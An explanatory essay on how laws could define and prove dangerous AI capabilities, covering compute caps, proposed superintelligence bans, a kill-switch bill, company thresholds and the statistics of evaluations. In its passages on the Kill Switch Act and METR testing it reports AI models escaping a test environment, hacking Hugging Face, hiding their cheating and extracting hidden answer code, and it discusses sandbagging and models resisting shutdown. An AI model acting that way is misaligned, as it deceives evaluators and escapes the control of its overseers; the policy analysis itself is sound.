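A cap on compute does little to stop people from inventing better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 improvements to pre-training used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each one. About half could still have been developed if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s. MIRI's agreement lets people keep 16 without monitoring.

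The count covers only pre-training, and it may overstate how far researchers could get with so few chips. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer would still need a large cluster to find out which were worth using. A cap would therefore slow research to some extent, but Scher argues that neither chip controls nor research restrictions would be enough alone.

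The agreement covers research that would greatly improve the training of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute it needs. It also covers methods for training across scattered clusters, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Officials would classify each activity as banned or as controlled, which means inspectors would monitor it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

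Inspectors would enforce this mainly by monitoring people. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier development, and suggests interviews, resident auditors and rewards for whistleblowers. He estimates that making the research illegal would reduce research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. Interviews would be much less effective if AI systems did most of the research, since people can copy a small model and run it on ordinary hardware.

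### Whether the line stays bright

Above 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's test remains a bright-line rule, apart from the exemptions. Below 10^22 FLOP, a developer needs no approval, but the research restrictions apply at any amount of compute. A student could legally train small models on a gaming PC but would break the law if one of them tested a way to "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" for general-purpose AI. "Dramatically" is a standard rather than a numerical limit, and the student may not know how large the reduction is until after the experiment.

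Between the two thresholds, developers may use only techniques on an approved list. The list is better than a ban on "novel" methods because developers can check it before starting. But a developer who altered a listed algorithm would insist that it was still the approved technique, and the inspector would have to decide how much change makes a method different.

Engineers adjust their methods in every training run, so this question would come up constantly. The hardest cases would involve data. MIRI's definition of a method includes the selection and generation of training data, which Epoch AI suspects is the source of most efficiency gains. Hardly any run would pass if inspectors treated every new selection of data as a new method, but if they ignored such changes, models trained under the cap would keep getting more capable. Scher suggests having AI systems review the code for new algorithms,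 but deliberately leaves open where the boundary of restricted research should lie.

The agreement reduces some of this uncertainty by having officials answer researchers' questions in advance. A researcher who got a clear answer would have little basis to complain of unfair notice. But a university could still lose its training run because the American and Chinese inspectors disagreed, or because one of their governments objected for reasons unrelated to safety.

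In the United States, the research ban would also face a free-speech challenge, because it covers teaching and publishing. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy was constitutional.

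Aguirre and Miotti avoid these disputes by leaving research unrestricted and letting an agency lower the cap as algorithms improve. The agency would have to judge for itself how much they had improved, and published estimates differ widely. But it would make that judgement once for all developers, and each would then have a numerical limit to work with.

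## Bans and stop orders written as capability definitions

Miotti, Aguirre and MIRI would all cap compute because developers can count it in advance, but they worry about what a system will be able to do. Some legislators write capabilities into the law itself. They have to decide whom to compare the system with, how many skills it needs, and whether to judge it as built or as others could modify it.

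### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023 defined the models it covered twice. The first definition, which *Legal Considerations* quotes, described a model with at least tens of billions of weights, trained on broad data and usable in many contexts. Such a model qualified if it exhibited, or "could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health and safety. The order gave three examples:

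- making it substantially easier for non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting security flaws in many kinds of target
- evading human control or oversight through deception or concealment.

The words "such as" leave the list of dangers open to additions. This does little harm in a reporting rule, but under a criminal ban a prosecutor could add a fourth danger that the developer had never considered.

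The weapons example is better drafted than the phrase it illustrates, "high levels of performance", which gives no basis for comparison. The example names a group of people, non-experts, and a change in what they can do. Testers can estimate that change by giving some novices the model and others only a search engine, then comparing the results. The order did not define how large a difference would be "substantial".

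The clause about modification addresses a weakness of safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can often remove the refusals with a little further training. For the same reason, the order covered models even if their developers had added safeguards against misuse. But the order didn't define "easily" by any limit on cost, time or skill. An expert with the weights may need an afternoon to do what a student with only a chat window can't do at all.

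Because of its conditions on size and data, the first definition would also have excluded a protein-design model with two billion weights, trained only on biological sequences, no matter how much it helped someone make a weapon.

The second definition was a placeholder based on compute. The order required the Commerce Department to write technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until it did, the order's compute thresholds of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models, determined who had to report. The lower threshold would have covered some of the specialised programs that the first definition left out.

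Biden's drafters used the capability wording to state what they feared, but while the placeholder applied, compute determined who had to report. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations that could teach novices to make nerve agents would have met the first definition, but its developer would not have had to report it. *Legal Considerations* describes the first definition as relying on subjective evaluations, and the second as objective criteria that a laboratory can consult.

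### How the superintelligence ban changed in twenty days

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act attaches a capability definition to a criminal prohibition. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published on 3 September 2026, gave two tests, and a system that met either would be illegal. Both tests are narrower in the press release that accompanied the bill on 23 September, which Orlando Advocate reprints in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

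| | Summary, 3 September | Press release, 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | Capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance | Capabilities that exceed it |
| Breadth | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | "Most domains" |
| Modification | Includes systems that "can easily be modified" to qualify | Not mentioned |
| Danger to humanity | Able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government | Able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

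Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the bill's text much as the press release does, except that the comparison covers most domains "or tasks".

Dropping the word "match" greatly narrows the ban. The first wording would in effect have banned AGI under the name of superintelligence, while the later wording allows a system that only equals people.

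Neither version specifies which humans a system should be compared with. Sanders and Casar refer only to human performance, whereas Aguirre compares full AGI with top human experts and Bloomington's ordinance requires a system to vastly outperform any human. An ordinary chatbot already knows more chemistry than the average adult, but beating the best chemists at chemistry and the best barristers at law is much harder. American courts generally resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so a judge might well choose the harder comparison, and the ban would then apply later than its sponsors expect.

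A "most domains" test requires a list of domains, and the result depends on how the list is divided. Suppose a system outperforms people at mathematics, programming and translation, but not at law, medicine, history or management. It outperforms them in three of seven domains, so it is legal. If the list splits mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics, and programming into websites and operating systems, the same system outperforms people in six of ten domains and is illegal. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* makes a similar objection. Computers have beaten people at specialised tasks for decades, so a regulator would have to decide when improvements across a broad enough range become unacceptable.

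An agency could publish a list of domains with a test for each. Developers would then know what to measure, but they could also keep a system legal by leaving it weak in a few subjects. For example, the ban might not cover a system that was superhuman at engineering but knew no history or law.

The comparison with people also leaves out autonomy. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that, on the day he announced the bill, Sanders described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". His description includes both intelligence and autonomy, and it specifies which humans he means. The bill's first test includes only the intelligence condition, so it would forbid a brilliant system that only answers questions, which Aguirre counts as a tool.

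### Answering for what others could do

An earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also uses the phrase "can easily be modified". It defines superintelligence as AI that exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit, "all of the characteristics" on a list. Requiring all of them makes this definition harder to meet than one with two alternative tests. The consequence is also milder. As MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* explains, developers of the most advanced systems would have to disclose essentially everything about them to a federal evaluation programme before deployment. The loose phrase does little harm there because an evaluator then examines the system.

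In a ban, the phrase makes a developer responsible for what other people could do to its product. This is partly fair, because without such a clause a company could sell an oracle and separately publish the software that turns it into an agent. But people keep inventing better scaffolding. A model that nobody could easily have turned into a superintelligence in March might fall under the ban in October because a stranger published a new way to link copies together, even though its developer did nothing.

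Drafters could limit the clause to methods already known when the developer released the model, and to changes costing less than a stated sum. A developer could then test for them before release. The limit would let through some models that later turned out to be dangerous, and a regulator would need a separate power to recall them.

### Destroying or disempowering humanity

The second test describes the harm itself, so it covers a dangerous system even if that system is weak at most subjects. MIRI's draft agreement has almost the same definition, but a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the definition is met, because the agreement includes a presumption against anyone who breaks the training limits.

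Without that presumption, the test is extremely hard to apply. Nobody can directly test whether a system can overthrow a government, so the evidence would consist of smaller tests and an expert's extrapolation from them. The answer also depends on the government. A system that could disable one country's power grid might fail against another's, and the same weights would become less dangerous after an upgrade to the grid's defences. A court would have to judge an imagined event, much as judges did under the clause that the Supreme Court struck down in *Johnson*.

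Removing "undermining" from the published wording was an improvement because the word is too broad. Both a very good satirist and a chatbot that persuades millions of people not to trust election results arguably undermine the government. Overthrowing a government is at least a recognisable event.

The new Department of Artificial Intelligence would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built. That could work for a system that meets only the first test, such as one that answers questions very well but has no means of acting. A system that meets the second test could, by definition, disempower humanity, so the department might be unable to destroy it.

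### The precursor clause

The bill has another capability trigger that would probably take effect much sooner. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Journalists differ on how strict this provision is. Tom's Guide calls it a restriction on certain systems, and Stan calls a system's ability to change its own functions a warning sign.

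If used as a ban, the clause would cover many harmless products. A poker program that bluffs deceives humans, and so does a language model playing the murderer in a mystery game. A coding assistant that edits the file of instructions it reads before each task modifies its own functions. A narrower clause could cover deception only when the system misleads its developer or a regulator about its own abilities or actions, and self-modification only when the system changes its weights or removes a control.

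Casar's statements suggest that he has a narrower ban in mind. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. A court could examine how a company developed its last model much more easily than it could decide whether the model was superhuman. However, the words "without human input" would exempt a company that kept one engineer to approve each step, so a drafter would need to specify how much human involvement is enough to avoid the ban.

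### The pause and the penalties

The bill's pause on advanced AI would start at once and is triggered by the threshold of 10^25 operations, not by any of these definitions. The Standard reports that under the House bill the department's secretary would adjust that threshold every year. Stan explains that after the pause, companies would need authorisation from the department in the form of a charter. Roll Call adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before release.

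Prosecutors would therefore mostly rely on compute. During the pause they would have to prove that a company trained a system with more than 10^25 operations, and afterwards that it did so without a charter. They would need the definition of superintelligence only for systems trained with less compute and for companies with charters. Superintelligence is more likely to appear at the chartered companies, since they could legally train the largest models. But the department could write limits into their charters and inspect the companies, which would be quicker and more precise than a criminal trial over whether a system exceeds human cognition in most domains.

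People who violate the pause or the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Standard reports that the prison terms apply to individuals who recklessly breach certain provisions, and that others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution, in which the company loses its charter and permanently stops doing business. Tom's Guide reports that the government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation.

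In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that a developer knew its system was superintelligent. Developers would therefore have much less reason to avoid testing, since training a very large model and refusing to test it could itself be evidence of recklessness. But the prosecutor would still have to prove that the system met the definition.

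S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, but TechRadar reports that Sanders intends to revive the legislation when the new Congress convenes. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said that the bill faced long odds under Republican control, but according to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Democrats won both chambers in November. President Trump could still veto it, and he told the United Nations in September that his administration would "only encourage superintelligence". Reintroducing the bill would also let the sponsors specify which humans it refers to.

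### A stop order for one system

The AI Kill Switch Act would let an official order a company to stop a particular system after finding it too dangerous, but it doesn't define a forbidden kind of system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed it in July 2026, the same week OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

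Under the bill described in *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary, and decide whether a model posed an unacceptable risk to public safety or national security. The secretary could then order the company to shut down, suspend or slow the model. Companies would have to report serious safety incidents to the government and maintain the technical means to obey such an order.

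Fixed numbers decide who is within reach. The bill applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally to models developed with at least $100 million of computing. "Unacceptable risk" is an open standard, but the bill lists events that could justify an order:

- a model tries to conceal its capabilities or evade a shutdown order
- an incident kills at least ten people
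- an incident causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- people lose control of a model in some other way.

Deaths and dollars are easy to count, though the government would still have to show that the model caused them. The other two events are harder to determine. The Hugging Face attack doesn't appear to have killed anyone. Axios reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, but that is different from hiding their capabilities. The government would probably have relied on the last item, which is nearly as open-ended as "unacceptable risk".

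A duty to report incidents also helps only if the company discovers them in time. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the sponsors say that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

An open standard is easier to defend here than in a criminal ban, because the company is punished only for disobeying an order about a named model. A judge could review the secretary's reasons and evidence without deciding what superintelligence is. Companies could face civil penalties of up to $20 million a day. At the maximum rate, 25 days of penalties would equal the smallest covered company's annual AI revenue.

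But the order comes after somebody has built the dangerous system, and usually after it has done something alarming. It also covers only the copies that the company controls, so it couldn't stop a model whose weights people had already downloaded. The spending condition would exclude efficient models. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and a later developer could match the abilities of a model trained at that cost for much less. A law that relies on shutdown would also do little to reassure people who fear that the first superintelligence will resist it.

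The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for stronger safeguards, backs the Kill Switch Act but wouldn't endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

Lieu's office said on 23 July that the House was set to consider the bill, but it has not become law. After the November elections, Landes still described the administration as relying on voluntary commitments instead of binding safety rules.

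### The thresholds that companies write

AI companies' own capability thresholds use more exact language than these bills. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical level if it could open up unprecedented new ones. In biology and chemistry, High means the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. In cybersecurity, Critical includes a model that, when given tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

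Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers significantly helping people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use known types of weapon. CB-2 covers helping more capable groups, such as expert teams with moderate resources, make novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

These thresholds specify the user and the harm, and OpenAI's High level for biology also uses a baseline fixed in 2021. The fixed baseline prevents a company from defending a dangerous product by pointing to its competitors' equally dangerous ones. A company could use that defence if a law depended on whether a model gives more help than people can already get elsewhere, because each new model on the market would raise the baseline.

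A court couldn't use the thresholds as they stand, however, because "meaningful" and "significant" have no agreed size. A legislature or agency would have to specify an experiment and a result. For example, if 10 per cent of novices with a search engine can complete a laboratory procedure, a model might exceed the threshold when 20 per cent of novices with its help can do so. The rule would also have to specify who chooses the novices, how much time they get, and how hard the testers must work to get the model to cooperate.

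OpenAI came closer to a numerical threshold in its Critical level for AI self-improvement. A model can reach that level in one of two ways, one of which is to bring about a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. A court could measure the elapsed time, but it would still need to decide how much progress makes a generation, and the company would have some influence over the answer because it names its own models.

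The companies also apply their thresholds themselves and can rewrite them. If a statute banned whatever OpenAI rates Critical, OpenAI could change the scope of the ban by editing its framework. To prevent this, the legislature would have to copy the wording of one version into the law and have an outside body decide whether a model meets it.

Writing a capability threshold into criminal law would change the burden of proof. Companies sometimes treat a model as having crossed a threshold because they can't rule it out. That is a sensible way to decide on safeguards, but a criminal court has to acquit if there is reasonable doubt. A licensing law could keep this cautious approach by requiring the developer to show that its model is below the threshold before it gets a license.

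A legislator who borrowed these definitions for a ban would also have to reconsider the capability level, because the companies chose the thresholds to decide when to add safeguards. Since 2025, OpenAI has sold models that it treats as High in biology. A ban with the same wording would have taken those models off the market, even if their safeguards were working.

### Three hard cases

The first case is a program, built with a billion weights and 10^23 operations, that designs pathogens better than any biologist and does nothing else. The second is a system with no tools, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, that answers questions better than experts in most fields. The third is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

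| | Pathogen designer | Question-answerer | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, first definition | No, too small and narrow | Depends on its skill at dangerous tasks | Depends on its skill at dangerous tasks |
| Superintelligence ban, 3 September wording | No | Yes | Arguable |
| Superintelligence ban, 23 September wording | No | Yes | Less likely |
| Precursor clause, read as a ban | Yes | Probably | Probably |
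| Pause at 10^25 operations | No | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Kill Switch Act | No, too cheap | If the secretary finds an unacceptable risk | If the secretary finds an unacceptable risk |

The pathogen designer is the most immediately dangerous of the three in the wrong hands, and only the precursor clause covers it. A definition of superintelligence is the wrong way to regulate it, because a program can help make weapons without general intelligence. The pathogen designer is also a tool in Aguirre's sense, so a law that banned only non-tools would allow it too. Legislators who worry about such programs need a separate rule, such as requiring a licence to possess them.

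The question-answering system meets the first test of superintelligence because that test ignores autonomy. The second test requires the ability to plan humanity's defeat and carry it out. The system could perhaps write the plan, but it would need people to act on it. If the law counts easy modification, that need disappears, because a customer can give the system tools to act with. The 3 September wording would therefore treat a question-answering system as an agent. Supporters of a ban might welcome that, but supporters of tool AI should not, since a superhuman question-answering system under human control is one of the things they want people to be able to build.

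Astra shows how much depends on the choice between "match" and "exceed". OpenAI released it on 3 September, the day Sanders announced the bill, and Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, which others dispute. Under the wording published that day, a prosecutor could have quoted Brockman as evidence that his company had built something illegal. Under the later wording, AGI isn't enough, and the prosecutor would have to show that Astra exceeds people in most domains. In both cases, OpenAI could call respected experts who think Astra falls short, and their honest disagreement with the prosecution's experts would probably be enough to acquit. Executives would also learn not to make such remarks.

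A compute threshold would settle the question without experts. Epoch AI estimates that even GPT-4 exceeded the bill's threshold, so Astra very likely does too. The Standard reports that the pause would stop companies from deploying unreleased systems, so OpenAI could apparently keep selling Astra. But read literally, the ban on modifying covered systems would forbid OpenAI from retraining Astra to refuse dangerous requests more often.

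## Evaluation results as legal evidence

If OpenAI had to defend Astra against a ban on superintelligence, most of the trial would be about test results. Companies already use such results to decide on safeguards, where a rough answer is enough, but in a lawsuit each side hires experts to find fault with them. American federal judges also screen scientific evidence before a jury hears it. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), they consider whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards governing its use, and how widely the field accepts it. Most capability evaluations would be weak on error rate, because researchers know very little about how often a model that fails a test actually has the ability.

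### From threat scenario to verdict

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a fairly typical evaluation, in which a lawyer could challenge a choice at every step.

Evaluators start with a threat scenario, a description of how harm would occur. AISI's scenario was an attacker who already has access to a company's network and tells the model to take over the network. Anthropic's lawyer would argue that a real attacker has to get in first. A scenario can also be too narrow for a prosecutor. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so it excludes a model that could bankrupt a medium-sized town.

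The evaluators then turn the scenario into tasks. AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, and estimated that a human would need 20 hours. The simulation had no defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. If a ban mentioned only "hardened" targets, the defence could rely on that admission alone.

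Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's capabilities. AISI gave the model up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that it was still getting further as the budget grew. OpenAI tests a version of its model that rarely refuses, using the best scaffolding available, to approximate what a determined criminal could get out of it. A prosecutor can always argue that the testers should have tried harder, while a company can argue that the testers tried harder than any criminal would, especially if they removed refusals that customers can't remove.

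Someone also has to choose which measure to use. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Its score could therefore be 30 per cent or 69 per cent, and the parties would argue about which measure the legislature intended.

Deciding whether a model has reached a capability level is the least constrained step in an evaluation. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but the finding that a model has reached a level also reflects "holistic judgment". The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders, makes that finding and recommends safeguards, which senior management can reject. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists how to decide that a model has crossed a threshold as a question the industry hasn't answered. Even when people agree on a score, they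 can disagree about what it means outside the test. According to Epoch AI, sceptics point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch caused no catastrophe.

### What a few runs can prove

Suppose testers run a model 20 times on a simulated attack and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20. To find the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95 per cent confidence, set that chance to 5 per cent:

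(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

A model that succeeds 14 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of failing 20 runs in a row. When a model fails every run in a larger test, the upper limit on its success rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of runs. Testers therefore need about 300 straight failures to show that the true rate is below 1 per cent.

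This matters because attackers can try again. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of failing all 20 evaluation runs and appearing harmless. A criminal who ran the same model 100 times would have a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent and that failure has no consequences for the criminal, which is less true against a defended network.

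Mythos Preview's 3 completions in 10 attempts are also compatible with a wide range of true success rates, from about 7 to 65 per cent. If a law forbids models that "can" take over such a network, one completion is enough, whatever the true rate. If it forbids models that do so "reliably", or more than half the time, ten attempts are too few to decide the question. With 30 completions in 100 attempts, the range would narrow to roughly 21 to 40 per cent, and the defence could show that the model succeeds less than half the time.

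In May, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). This was double the earlier version's success rate, but two equally able models could differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. AISI had other evidence of improvement, and a warning doesn't require statistical proof. In court, however, a company that sold the newer version could correctly argue that nobody had shown this result to be more than luck.

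Running an evaluation more times reduces only the uncertainty that comes from chance, so a judge would still need other evidence to decide whether the network was realistic and the testers were competent.

### Three disputed results

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, measures the length of task a model can handle. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The calculated task length depended on how METR treated such attempts.

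| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's normal practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If a law banned models with a time horizon above 40 hours, a working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would be legal under METR's normal treatment of cheating and illegal under the other two. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The right treatment depends on what the legislature is worried about. If it wants to know whether a model can do a programmer's job, it should count cheating as failure, but if it is worried about models getting around the limits people set, it should probably treat cheating as the most alarming result in the evaluation.

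METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. That judgement seems reasonable, but a court that accepted it in a case against OpenAI would be relying on data from the defendant.

The next dispute concerns ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, using the same weights. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and manages its memory. With the Standard harness, which produced the lower score, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, it keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next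 and condenses long histories. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent through the adapter, 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness.

ARC Prize regards the Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies, and the adapter as a measure of how a model performs with the features its developer built for it. A ban on dangerous capabilities should use the higher score, since customers get those features. But a company could argue that only a neutral test treats companies equally, and quote ARC Prize in support.

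Comparing the model with people is no easier. Through the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human on 96 per cent of levels, which a prosecutor could present as proof that it exceeds human performance. But the human figure is the median among players who finished the level, so it ignores everyone who gave up. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are narrow and follow fixed rules. People also repeat scores without saying how the model was tested. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that news reports, including its own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the lower score came from the Standard harness.

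OpenAI had noticed the effect earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The company wanted a higher score, so it published the method. If a high score could have made its product illegal, it would have had good reason to withhold the method and defend the official harness for its simplicity.

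The third dispute comes from an experiment by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly divided 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use leading AI models without safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

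A company could truthfully tell a court that AI gave novices no statistically significant help. But the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are also consistent with AI making novices two and a half times as likely to succeed. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of people to succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

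A regulator could find more helpful figures elsewhere in the paper. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the comparison group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended regularly, the rates were 80 and 63 per cent, and the difference was significant. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. But Hong and colleagues devised the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the company's lawyer would accuse the regulator of picking the number it liked.

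The lawyer would also ask why the researchers lowered the pass mark for producing virus after the research trial had ended. They had a technical reason and made the change before anyone analysing the data knew which participants had used AI, but the lawyer would still question them about it at length.

A larger trial would help. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent, researchers would need roughly 435 people in each group, nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues had. They would also have to report the results quickly, because the 2025 trial did so six months after it finished, when its models were no longer the best available.

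### Why a failed test proves little

When a model completes a task, the evaluator knows that it can do so under those conditions, but a failure could be due to inability, a bad prompt, a missing tool, too small a budget or a bug in the test. OpenAI's framework treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use the same weights.

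AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control systems. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but AISI warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part. In May a newer version completed the network in 3 of 10 attempts. This doesn't prove that the April version could have done it, since the two versions differ. But if permission to sell Mythos had been granted because of the April failure, that evidence would have been out of date about a month later.

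Successes can mislead too, usually because the model has seen the answers in training. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company worried that Astra might have seen the answers, so it built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August. While working on them, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. This is much stronger evidence than the perfect score, because Astra can't have memorised unreported flaws.

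A model may also notice that it is being tested, or do worse in a test than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed sandbagging as something to study, and proposed assuming a cautious upper bound on a model's abilities where testers can't overcome it. METR observed in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of evaluations and current auditing methods to get worse. If he is right, low scores will be least convincing for the most capable models, the ones a ban targets. He also expects models to gain abilities that OpenAI can't predict and may not be testing for.

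In late November OpenAI proposed basing shared thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to company figures reported by Free Press Journal, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, where lower is better. OpenAI says that transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8. Developers can measure perplexity on a very large amount of text, so chance hardly affects the result, and they don't have to elicit any particular behavior from the model.

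Perplexity would make poor evidence in other ways. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from the company's internal code. Perplexity is also the loss that scaling laws predict, so it is a similarly weak guide to any particular ability.

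### The burden of proof

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the level for models that can break into many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as a preliminary finding from internal evaluations and expert assessments. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, after more tests, it announced that Astra had reached the level. A law banning models at this level could have applied to Astra from 7 August if the developer had to prove that its model was below the level, but only from 1 September if the regulator had to prove that the model had reached it.

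| Who must prove what | 7 August | 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must show that the model is below the threshold | Banned | Banned |
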